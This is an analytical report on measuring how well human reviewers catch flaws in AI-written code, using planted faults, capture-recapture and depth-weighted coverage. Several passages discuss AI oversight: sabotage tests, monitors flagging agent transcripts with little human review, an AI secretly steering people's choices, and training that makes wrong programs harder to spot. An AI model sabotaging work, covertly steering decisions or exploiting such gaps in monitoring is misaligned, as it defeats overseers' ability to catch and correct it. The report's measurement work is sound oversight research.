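In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Any method that adds work to each review makes this shortage of review time worse. The hypothetical reviewer with 480 minutes a day finds 31% of flaws when spending five minutes on each of 96 changes. If answering questions takes another five minutes per change, they can review only 48. To find as many flaws in a day as before, they would have to catch 63% of the flaws in those 48. Ten minutes of ordinary reading would catch 51%, so the questions are worth asking only if they help considerably more than five extra minutes of reading.

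At Bosch, perspective-based reading took at most about a quarter more time per person than the checklist, but it took less time per defect found in all three runs.

Companies can also reserve the more demanding methods for their most important work. *Vibe Coding* describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon, during which changes to about 335 critical systems needed two reviewers and formal documentation and approval. Applying these rules only to critical systems limits the extra work. But both reviewers can still sign off without examining the change closely, as with the nurses' double checks, unless somebody asks what they found.

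#### Understanding a change and finding its flaw

A reviewer can understand how a change works and still miss what is wrong with it. A score of 3 was enough to pass the explanation gate, and only higher scores required any mention of unusual inputs or possible bugs. A participant could therefore pass with a good explanation of why the code works, even if it fails in some cases. The maintenance task measured whether people could work on a program later, not whether they would have rejected a faulty change during review.

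Comprehension audits make this separation on purpose. In another of the proposal's fictional cases, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result, reports the second run and can't justify leaving out the first. The auditors recommend more rigour but give a pass, because the engineer knows what he did and can reason about it. Bodkin and colleagues want a clear signal of lost understanding, and failing every team that made a mistake would make that signal less clear. But a flawed contribution can therefore pass, so the pass rate can't be used to estimate the probability of detecting a flaw.

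Perspective-based reading ties the reviewer's work more directly to finding defects. The reviewer has to compare a test result or a description with the specification, and where they disagree, there is probably a defect.

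## Measuring catch rates with planted faults and repeated review

An organisation can estimate detection probability directly by planting faults in its reviewers' ordinary work and calculating the share they catch.

Planting faults is now routine in airport screening, but the idea predates it. Schwaninger and Wales point out in *One Year Later* that in 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent was already discussing suggestions to do this with industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar.

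### Fictitious weapons in X-ray images

Most airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, a bomb or another banned item to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should notice the item and call for a search. The software then displays a message that the item was fictitious, or that the screener missed it if they didn't respond in time.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses these images to monitor screeners and to keep them alert to items they rarely see, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Airport managers check the results monthly and send anyone who scores below a target percentage for retraining. TSA keeps the target and the scores secret, so the public can't tell what share of projected weapons American screeners catch.

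TSA's own data were incomplete. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. Some new X-ray machines had run for long periods with the projection software switched off, and older ones could not upload results automatically. GAO recommended that TSA collect complete results and has since marked that recommendation as implemented.

TSA also used the results to revise its library of images. It might replace an image that nearly everyone caught with a harder one, and reconsider an image people often missed in case it was unrealistically difficult. This keeps the test challenging but makes trends hard to interpret, because removing the easiest images lowers the average catch rate even if screeners are as good as before. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of representative items and allowing for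 each image's difficulty, which depends partly on the object's angle and the clutter around it.

Published data from one European airport cover 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected images over four years. A screener's score needed about 100 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between screeners rather than chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. Twenty images would give a reliability of only about 0.3, according to the standard formula relating reliability to test length. A software team that planted 20 faults per reviewer would therefore have little basis for ranking its reviewers.

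The scores also predicted how the screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that the scores measure more than skill at spotting projected images. However, airports were already relying on them while their reliability and validity were still poorly researched, according to the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

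Covert tests can also give misleading results. TSA ran roughly 6,500 a year in one programme. In 2015 it concluded that earlier results from a covert-testing programme were unreliable and probably too favourable, and it then hired a contractor to run independent tests as a check.

US regulators impose a similar requirement on clinical laboratories, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Laboratories must process samples whose correct results the regulator knows but they don't, alongside real patients' samples. Laboratories that don't comply risk sanctions. However, if staff can tell which samples are tests, even without knowing the correct results, they may take more care with them than with patients' samples. The score will then reflect the laboratory's best work rather than its usual work.

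### How many planted faults are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults. Their catch rate is 60%, but chance has a large influence on a sample this small. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If reviewers catch a share p̂ of n faults, the ends of the interval are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

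where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 of 20, the interval runs from 39% to 78%, so the reviewers may be missing about a fifth of such faults or about three-fifths.

| Faults caught | Catch rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

Estimating a catch rate near 60% to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 90 planted faults, and halving that margin takes about 370. Even catching 20 faults out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 84%.

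Detecting a change in the catch rate takes more planted faults than measuring a single rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, a company would need nearly 400 planted faults before the change and as many after it. Airports can detect much smaller changes because they project so many images. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of screeners under high workload whose catch rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast. If that meant a fall from 90% to 88%, researchers would need about 3,800 images from each period for the same 80% chance of detecting it.

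These calculations treat each fault as a separate trial, but results from the same reviewer are not fully independent. If differences between reviewers account for a tenth of the variation in outcomes, 100 faults divided among five reviewers provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. Dividing the faults among more reviewers reduces this problem. Showing every reviewer the same few faults causes a similar problem, because the result then depends heavily on which faults the company chose.

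A company also needs to plant enough faults of each kind. If it plants 100 faults, 20 of each of five kinds, its overall catch rate will be fairly precise, but the rate for each kind will have the widest interval in the table. It should also count false alarms, which the catch rate leaves out.

### Do planted faults behave like real ones?

A large sample makes the catch rate for planted faults more precise, but real faults may be harder to find. Interviews and observations at airports have shown that screeners recognise some projected images because they look artificial. Suppose reviewers recognise 30% of planted faults as tests and always report those. If they catch 60% of all planted faults, they catch only 43% of the planted faults that look real. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that planted-fault tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect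 a test.

Someone planting a fault in code has to think of it first, and the easiest faults to think of may be small and local, such as a reversed comparison. A missing requirement, or a conflict between two distant files, is harder to plant and probably harder to catch. Planting copies of old bugs that reviewers once missed would make the faults more realistic, but would still leave out the bugs that nobody has ever found.

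Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on the use of AI to write, defend and test software, suggests a way to check for the problem:

ρ = (share of the author's own flaws that the reviewer misses) / (share of independently planted flaws that the reviewer misses)

If a reviewer misses 20% of independently planted faults but 50% of those an AI agent produces, ρ is 2.5, and the 80% catch rate on planted faults overstates how well the reviewer checks that agent's work. Ghanem developed the ratio mainly for AI systems that check other AI systems, which may share blind spots because they learned from similar data. He argues that people can also acquire an author's blind spots if they read its verdict before forming their own. The paper reports no measurements of ρ, and calculating it requires a set of the agent's own faults found by other means. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ again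 whenever the model changes, keeping the test faults secret, and replacing them regularly.

Planting faults can also change how people review. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so frequent planted faults may make reviewers more willing to report real ones. Airports want this effect. In an early test plan for the Federal Aviation Administration, Maguire and Dunn set out to test whether projected images could improve screeners' detection of explosives as well as measure it. But if planting changes how people review, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. If a team has ten real flaws in 1,000 changes and plants another 50, flaws become six times as common, and its catch rate may drop once the test ends. Planting faults less often would affect reviewers less, but a usable estimate would take longer.

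Missing a test weapon at an airport does no harm because the weapon exists only on the screen, but a reviewer who misses a fault planted in code will approve a real fault. The organisation therefore needs a way to remove the fault even if nobody notices it. It can keep a list of the changes that contain planted faults outside the review system and have software block them from merging. Somebody must also check afterwards that each fault is gone, including from any copies that colleagues made while the change was open. Testing in a separate copy of the code base is safer, but reviewers may realise that nothing there will reach users.

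### Estimating unseen flaws from two reviews

A team can also estimate its catch rate without planting faults, by having two people review the same work separately. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws and reviewer B finds 10, and six of these are the same. B found six of A's 12 flaws, which suggests that B catches half of all flaws. If B's ten flaws are half of the total, there are 20. In general,

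estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

Using each reviewer's findings as planted faults for the other gives estimated catch rates of 60% for A and 50% for B. Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws, so about four remain unseen.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the reviewers had found five flaws in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, with seven unseen. Seven in common would give a total of about 17, with two unseen. With six in common, an approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 16, the number already found, to 25.

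The larger problem is that the formula treats A's discoveries as a fair sample of all flaws. That assumption fails when the same flaws are hard for everyone, as in the earlier example of two nurses who each caught 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. If two reviewers with those catch rates check work containing 50 flaws of each kind, each will find about 60, with about 45 in common. The formula then estimates a total of 80 flaws. Since the reviewers have found 75 different flaws, the team would believe that five remain, when 25 do. The formula would also put each reviewer's catch rate at 75% instead of 60%.

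In the extreme case, neither reviewer can see a certain kind of flaw. If the work in the first example contained another ten flaws of that kind, the reviewers' lists would not change and the formula would still give 20, although the true total would be 30. Planting some flaws of that kind could reveal the problem, which no analysis of the two lists could do.

The estimate can also be too high. If one person looks mainly for security flaws and the other mainly for slow code, they will share few findings even if each is thorough in their own area. Suppose there are ten flaws of each type, and each reviewer catches 80% of their own type and 20% of the other. Each will find ten flaws and they will share about three, so the formula will estimate a total of about 31 instead of the actual 20. It therefore works poorly with methods that deliberately give reviewers different jobs, such as perspective-based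 reading.

False alarms also raise the estimate. If A had reported three more things that weren't flaws, the estimate in the first example would rise from 20 to 25. Somebody therefore has to verify each finding, and also decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same flaw. The reviewers must also work separately, because if B reads A's comments first, the overlap will grow and the estimated total will shrink.

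### Tracing defects back to their reviews

Organisations can also wait for flaws to surface and then look up how the faulty work was reviewed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to develop AI. A company would randomly select outputs, such as pull requests and analyses of experiments, and record whether a person reviewed each one, what kind of review it was, and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, how serious they were, and whether they surfaced during review, after review but before use, or later.

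These records give a catch rate for real flaws, which avoids the doubts about planted ones. If reviewers found 60 of the defects in a set of changes and 40 came to light later, they caught 60% of the known defects. Their true rate is lower if some defects are never found, and the measured rate falls as more are discovered. If only 20 of the 40 had come to light by the end of the first month, the measured rate at that point would have been 75%. A company that compares this quarter's changes with last year's should allow both the same time for defects to appear.

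If a company reserves its deepest reviews for its riskiest changes, those changes may have more defects afterwards even though the reviews worked. Comparisons of slow and fast readings of medical scans have the same problem. Randomly choosing some changes for deeper review would make comparisons between levels of review much fairer.

Chan and colleagues consider this one of the harder metrics to collect. Experts may disagree about whether a scientific analysis has a defect, and existing tests may be better at finding human errors than AI errors. Companies may also define review differently, which would make their defect rates hard to compare.

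### Testing the whole chain at AI companies

Chan and colleagues also propose controlled tests of whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system that researchers had told to sabotage its work. The company would report the percentage of attempts it detected, overall and by type of task. The tests would measure the company's ability to detect sabotage, not how often AI systems attempt it. They would have to take place in an isolated environment, which makes them safer but less realistic.

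Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, suggest that companies plant flaws throughout their agents' activity and report the share that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. They propose this because people see so little of the activity. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read roughly 50 after automated filtering and summarising. This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by agents and is separate from the ordinary review of code before merging.

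The measure needs a more exact definition of "identify". Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. Its monitors flag 80, an automated filter passes 40 of those to people, and people recognise 24. People also notice two of the 20 flaws that the monitors missed.

| Figure the company could report | Result |
|---|---|
| People's catch rate on the flagged flaws they saw | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Flaws that neither monitors nor people identified | 18 of 100 (18%) |
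| Flaws that no person recognised | 74 of 100 (74%) |

All three figures are correct. Pistillo and colleagues' wording gives 18%, but it counts a flaw as identified when a monitor flags it, even if nobody reads the flag or the reader dismisses it. If a human has to act before anything happens, 74% is the more relevant figure. Reporting the number of identified flaws that survives each stage would avoid the ambiguity and show where the company loses most of them.

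Planting flaws only at the start of the chain is also an inefficient way to test human reviewers. If 2% of planted flaws reached a human reviewer, a company would have to plant 5,000 to see how people handled 100. The company could also plant flaws directly in the reviewers' queue. That would measure their catch rate with far fewer planted flaws, but it would not show what happens to flaws that never reach them.

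Apollo has run tests like this on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues wrote that nobody had run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Companies may have run such tests privately, and Apollo may benefit from demand for more of them, but the two companies' statements support the claim that human review is largely unmeasured.

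Pistillo and colleagues would extend planted flaws to major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. The company would give the people in charge some deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many they overrode. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen it unprompted. An override rate similarly needs to be compared with the rejection rate for sound proposals, because a manager who rejects half of each kind is not telling them apart.

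## Computing and reporting coverage weighted by detection probability

A team can estimate its effective coverage if it has planted faults, counted how many its reviewers caught, and recorded how deeply they examined each item. It needs the record of depth because a catch rate from careful reviews doesn't apply to quick ones.

### The calculation

The team first sorts its changes into groups by some logged sign of depth, such as active review time per line. For each group, it calculates the catch rate for planted faults of one kind and multiplies it by the group's share of all changes. Adding up the results gives

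effective coverage = Σ (group's share of changes × group's catch rate),

where changes that nobody read have a catch rate of zero.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 AI-written changes, reviewers read 400 closely and skimmed 500, and nobody read the other 100. The reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted faults in the changes they read closely and 2 of 20 in those they skimmed. Nominal coverage is 90%, while effective coverage is

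0.4 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.1 × 0% = 29%.

Forty planted faults leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 39% to 78% for close reading and from 3% to 30% for skimming. With both catch rates at their lower ends, effective coverage would be 17%, and with both at their upper ends it would be 46%. That range is wider than a 95% interval for the total, because chance would seldom push both estimates to the same extreme. For a better approximation, the team can take the distance from each catch rate to the end of its interval, multiply it by the group's share, and add the results as squares:

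lower end: 29 − √((0.4 × 21)² + (0.5 × 7)²) ≈ 20

upper end: 29 + √((0.4 × 18)² + (0.5 × 20)²) ≈ 41.

The team could also skip the groups and plant faults in a random sample of all its changes, including ones nobody will read. The share caught would estimate effective coverage directly. Grouping takes fewer planted faults to reach the same precision. With the catch rates in the example, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 220 with groups and about 320 without. Groups also make the figure easier to update. If reviewers read only 200 changes closely next quarter and skim 700, nominal coverage stays at 90% but effective coverage drops to 19%, provided the catch rates haven't changed.

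Sorting reviews by time can misclassify them, however. A reviewer who glances at a change, spots the fault and spends ten minutes explaining it will look like a close reader. If this put the two successful skims in the example in the wrong group, the estimate would fall from 29% to 25%. Counting only the time before the first comment creates the opposite error, since a careful reader may find the fault early and look like a skimmer. The team could instead group reviews by each reviewer's usual pace on other changes, although that would miss reviews done in an unusual hurry.

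### Subtle flaws and uneven risk

The 29% applies only to the kind of fault the team planted. Suppose the team also planted faults that a reviewer can find only by comparing two files, and that close readers caught 4 of 20 of these and skimmers caught none of 20. Effective coverage for these faults is 8%, with an approximate 95% interval of 3% to 20%. The upper end is high partly because the skimmers' true catch rate could be up to 16% even though they caught none of 20. The team should report the 29% and the 8% separately, because averaging them would require knowing how common each kind of fault is in real changes.

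The two figures can also favour different ways of spending reviewers' time. Ghanem predicts, as a hypothesis to test, that when volume is high, people who audit a sample of an AI system's actions will catch more than people who have to approve every one. Suppose that in the example a close reading takes 20 minutes and a skim takes two, so that the 500 skims take as long as 50 close readings. If each change contained one ordinary fault, reviewers would catch 50 faults by skimming and 30 by close reading. If each contained one fault spanning two files, they would catch 10 by close reading and, going by the planted faults, none by skimming. Ghanem's prediction would therefore hold for faults spanning two files but not for ordinary ones.

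Even for a single kind of flaw, effective coverage isn't necessarily the share of flaws that reviewers catch, because some changes are more likely than others to contain one. Ghanem's model of a builder and a checker expresses the difference as a covariance:

flaws escaping per item = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance of the two rates.

If the 1,000 changes contain 100 ordinary flaws spread evenly, 71 will escape. If reviewers choose well what to read closely, so that 70 of the flaws are in the closely read changes, 25 in the skimmed ones and 5 in the unread ones, only about 55 will escape. The covariance is negative here because reviewers miss least where flaws are most common. It is positive when the work that is hardest to do correctly is also the hardest to check, the case that worries Ghanem. A team that knows which parts of its code have had the most bugs can allow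 for this by giving changes to those parts more weight.

### What a review record could hold

The calculation needs only one indicator of inspection depth, but a fuller record makes it easier to form sensible groups and check them. The table shows an invented entry for a change to a payment system.

| Field | Example entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | 14 minutes | Software |
| Parts opened | 9 of 12 files | Software |
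| Tests run | Sent the same payment request twice | Software or reviewer |
| Questions answered | Named the line that prevents a second charge | Reviewer |
| Reviewer's competence | Has written 30 changes to this component | Software |
| Outcome | Approved after one correction; no bug after 90 days | Software |

A "yes" in the record's questions field would be of little use without a note of how the reviewer reached it. *Code Review That Scales* (2025) uses the example of checking whether software blocks unauthorised users. A reviewer might only find the function meant to block them, trace every route to the protected operation, or attempt an unauthorised action. These checks provide different evidence, so the record should show which ones the reviewer did.

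Ghanem also suggests recording whether the reviewer formed a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and auditing records for missing fields. He argues that somebody who lacks the skill, information or time to judge an action should not count as overseeing it. A team that followed this rule would count such approvals as unread, which would lower its nominal coverage too.

The outcome should include times, since a flaw found too late can still do harm. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the delays between an AI agent's action, the automated flag, the human review and the remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This would count as a success in a detection rate, even though the run continued for another two and a half hours.

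The record in the table starts when the finished change reaches a reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest also looking at earlier stages, because people who direct AI agents may do much of their checking along the way. Besides code review, their candidate measures cover how concretely people specified the work, how far they questioned and redirected the agent, how often and how long they inspected its output, and how accurate the documentation is. Laboratories would have to extract most of these from transcripts, and nobody has piloted most of them. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the measures against the results of comprehension audits. For weighting coverage, comparing them with catch rates would be a more direct test. If people who question the agent more don't catch more planted faults, the number of questions shouldn't affect how the team groups its reviews.

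### Self-reported depth in cargo-crev

Some programmers already publish the depth of their reviews. The tool cargo-crev lets Rust programmers share signed reviews of the packages they depend on. The idea of recording review depth dates back to at least 2018, when the sample review in a forum proposal, *Idea for scalable code review/trust system*, had fields for thoroughness and understanding. *crev-proofs* (MaulingMonkey, 2019), a collection of one programmer's reviews, lists the official meaning of each level.

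| Level | Thoroughness | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| High | An hour or more per file | Complete |
| Medium | About 15 minutes per file | Good |
| Low | About 2 minutes per file | Some parts unclear |
| None | Seconds per file | Lacking |

Separate scales for thoroughness and understanding let a reviewer accurately record that they spent an hour on a file and still don't follow it. The verdict on the package is a third field, so a reviewer can approve the code while recording that they only looked at it quickly. The source code in Docs.rs' *crev-data 0.27.1* includes a ready-made positive review with low thoroughness and medium understanding.

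For reviews by AI models, the same code has fields for the model's name and version and for whether a person guided it during the review. If reviewers fill in these fields truthfully, anyone calculating human coverage can leave out reviews that a model did alone. AI reviewers following a set of cargo-crev instructions copied on the site SkillsMP are also supposed to list anything they didn't examine and why. Human reviewers could usefully do the same, because the next reader can learn where to look from a note such as "I did not check the database migration" but not from a rating of "medium".

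#### Comparing the ratings with logs

cargo-crev's thoroughness levels come with times, so software could check them. A reviewer who claims medium thoroughness for a 12-file change should have spent about three hours on it. If the log shows 20 minutes of active time, or 100 seconds per file, the review was closer to low. The levels are only a rough guide, though, because a file can have ten lines or two thousand.

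The log isn't always the better source, because it misses work done on another machine and can't record understanding. But reviewers may exaggerate, and even honest ones may misjudge themselves. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those participants were writing code, but reviewers who rely on an AI's explanation could easily become overconfident in the same way.

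To decide which source to trust, a team can group the same planted faults first by rating and then by logged time, and see which grouping better separates high catch rates from low ones. If reviewers who claim high understanding catch no more of the faults than those who claim medium, the rating adds nothing to the estimate. Large disagreements between the two sources are also a good place for an auditor to start.

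### Objections to a weighted figure

#### The estimate may not transfer

Reviewers' success with planted faults may not predict well how often they catch new kinds of flaw, or flaws in AI output that training has made more convincing. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators missed 1.6 times as many wrong programs after the model's training as before. If close readers in the example similarly missed 64% of an agent's own flaws instead of 40%, and skimmers still caught 10%, effective coverage would be 19%, just below the lower end of the 95% interval. That interval reflects the uncertainty from the small number of planted faults, but not from any difference between planted and real faults.

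No calculation can remove this problem, but the team can state which kinds of flaw it tested and which AI model wrote the code, mark other kinds of flaw as "not measured", and retest when the model changes. Nominal coverage has the same weakness in a worse form, because anyone who treats 90% coverage as 90% protection assumes that reviewers catch every kind of flaw.

#### Reviewers can pad the logs

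Any sign of depth is easy to fake once managers reward it, as the minimum withdrawal time for colonoscopies suggests. If reviewers left 250 of the skimmed changes open on their screens until the software counted them as closely read, effective coverage calculated with the old catch rates would appear to rise from 29% to 41.5%. But if the team measured the catch rates again, it would find that reviewers caught only about 41% of planted faults in the enlarged "closely read" group, and effective coverage would still be 29%.

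Padding therefore inflates the figure only while the team relies on old catch rates. This is a considerable advantage over directly reporting active time or files opened. Reviewers could still raise the figure dishonestly by learning to recognise planted faults.

#### Monitoring is a burden

Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what researchers are doing on their screens, including how much time they spend reviewing AI output. They would report only averages across all researchers but acknowledge that employees may worry about privacy. They also note that the software would miss mental effort and work away from the screen. Computing effective coverage requires less detail. The team has to know how many changes fall into each group, and it can publish those counts without naming anyone. It can also keep individual logs out of performance reviews. But testing whether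 particular reviewers are competent does require individual results, and those reviewers have good reason to ask who will see them.

Planting faults takes time too. At 20 minutes per close reading and two per skim, reviewing the 900 changes takes 150 hours. If preparing and later removing each planted fault takes 15 minutes, 220 faults take 55 hours, more than a third as long as the reviewing. More than one change in five would also contain a planted fault, which would probably change how reviewers search. A small team should therefore plant fewer faults and either accept a wide interval or combine several quarters. These problems are much smaller for a company with 100,000 changes, because the number of planted faults needed for a given margin barely depends on the number of changes.

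#### One number can hide weak spots

Two teams can have the same effective coverage of 29% even if one reads every change with the same moderate care and the other leaves 100 changes unread. If those 100 changes all affect the payment system, the second team has a serious problem that its total doesn't show.

A cargo-crev user reported a similar problem on GitHub. A reviewer had looked only at the few small edits leading to version 1.0.1 of a package and rated their understanding of those edits as high. The whole package then passed a check for high understanding, although trusted reviewers had understood only a very small part of it that well. The user suggested requiring every review that contributes to the result to meet the standard. That would have prevented this error, but it would also fail a thoroughly reviewed package if someone had only glanced at a one-word correction. Showing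 how much code received each level of review avoids both problems.

Breaking effective coverage down by the importance of the code also helps. Jane Street's *scrutinizing your code in style* describes how the company's review tool, Iron, assigns each part of the code a "scrutiny", which specifies the goals of the review, the number of reviewers and a whole number for how intense the review should be. The scrutiny sets out the intended review, which may differ from what reviewers did. But a company with such levels could report effective coverage for each, so that readers could see whether the unread changes were in the most sensitive code.

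### A report that a reader could check

A single weighted figure is convenient for following a trend or choosing between two ways of using reviewers' time. A table by depth is better for almost everything else, and anyone who has the table can work out the single figure. An organisation should therefore publish the table and put the weighted figures in its last row. For the example, the whole report could be this short:

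| Depth of review | Changes | Ordinary faults caught | Two-file faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read closely | 400 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Skimmed | 500 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Unread | 100 | None planted | None planted |
| Effective coverage (95% interval) | | 29% (20% to 41%) | 8% (3% to 20%) |

The counts matter more than the percentages, because a reader can use them to recalculate every figure in the last row, including the intervals.

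Readers need notes to interpret the table. The notes should define each depth of review by logged behaviour, such as "at least one minute of active time per 20 lines", and specify whether the person who ran the AI agent can count as a reviewer of its changes. They should also include the dates of the planted faults, the version of the AI model that wrote the changes, and how often reviewers objected to sound changes.

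Anyone reporting coverage also has to state in the notes what the total includes. Each week, people at Anthropic read 0.05% of the transcripts of agents' work that monitors flag. But Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and human coverage of all of these is at most 0.0001%, or one in a million. Both figures are correct, but they differ by a factor of at least 500.

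Readers can check the arithmetic, but only someone with access to the underlying logs can check the counts. An auditor could draw a random sample of review records and compare each with the logs. If all 59 records in a sample match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one record in twenty is wrong. The auditor could also plant a few faults of their own, which would show whether the organisation had chosen faults that were easy to find.

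An organisation that has never planted a fault can still publish the first two columns and write "not measured" in the others. Readers would then learn that more than half of its 900 reviews were skims, which the nominal coverage of 90% does not show.
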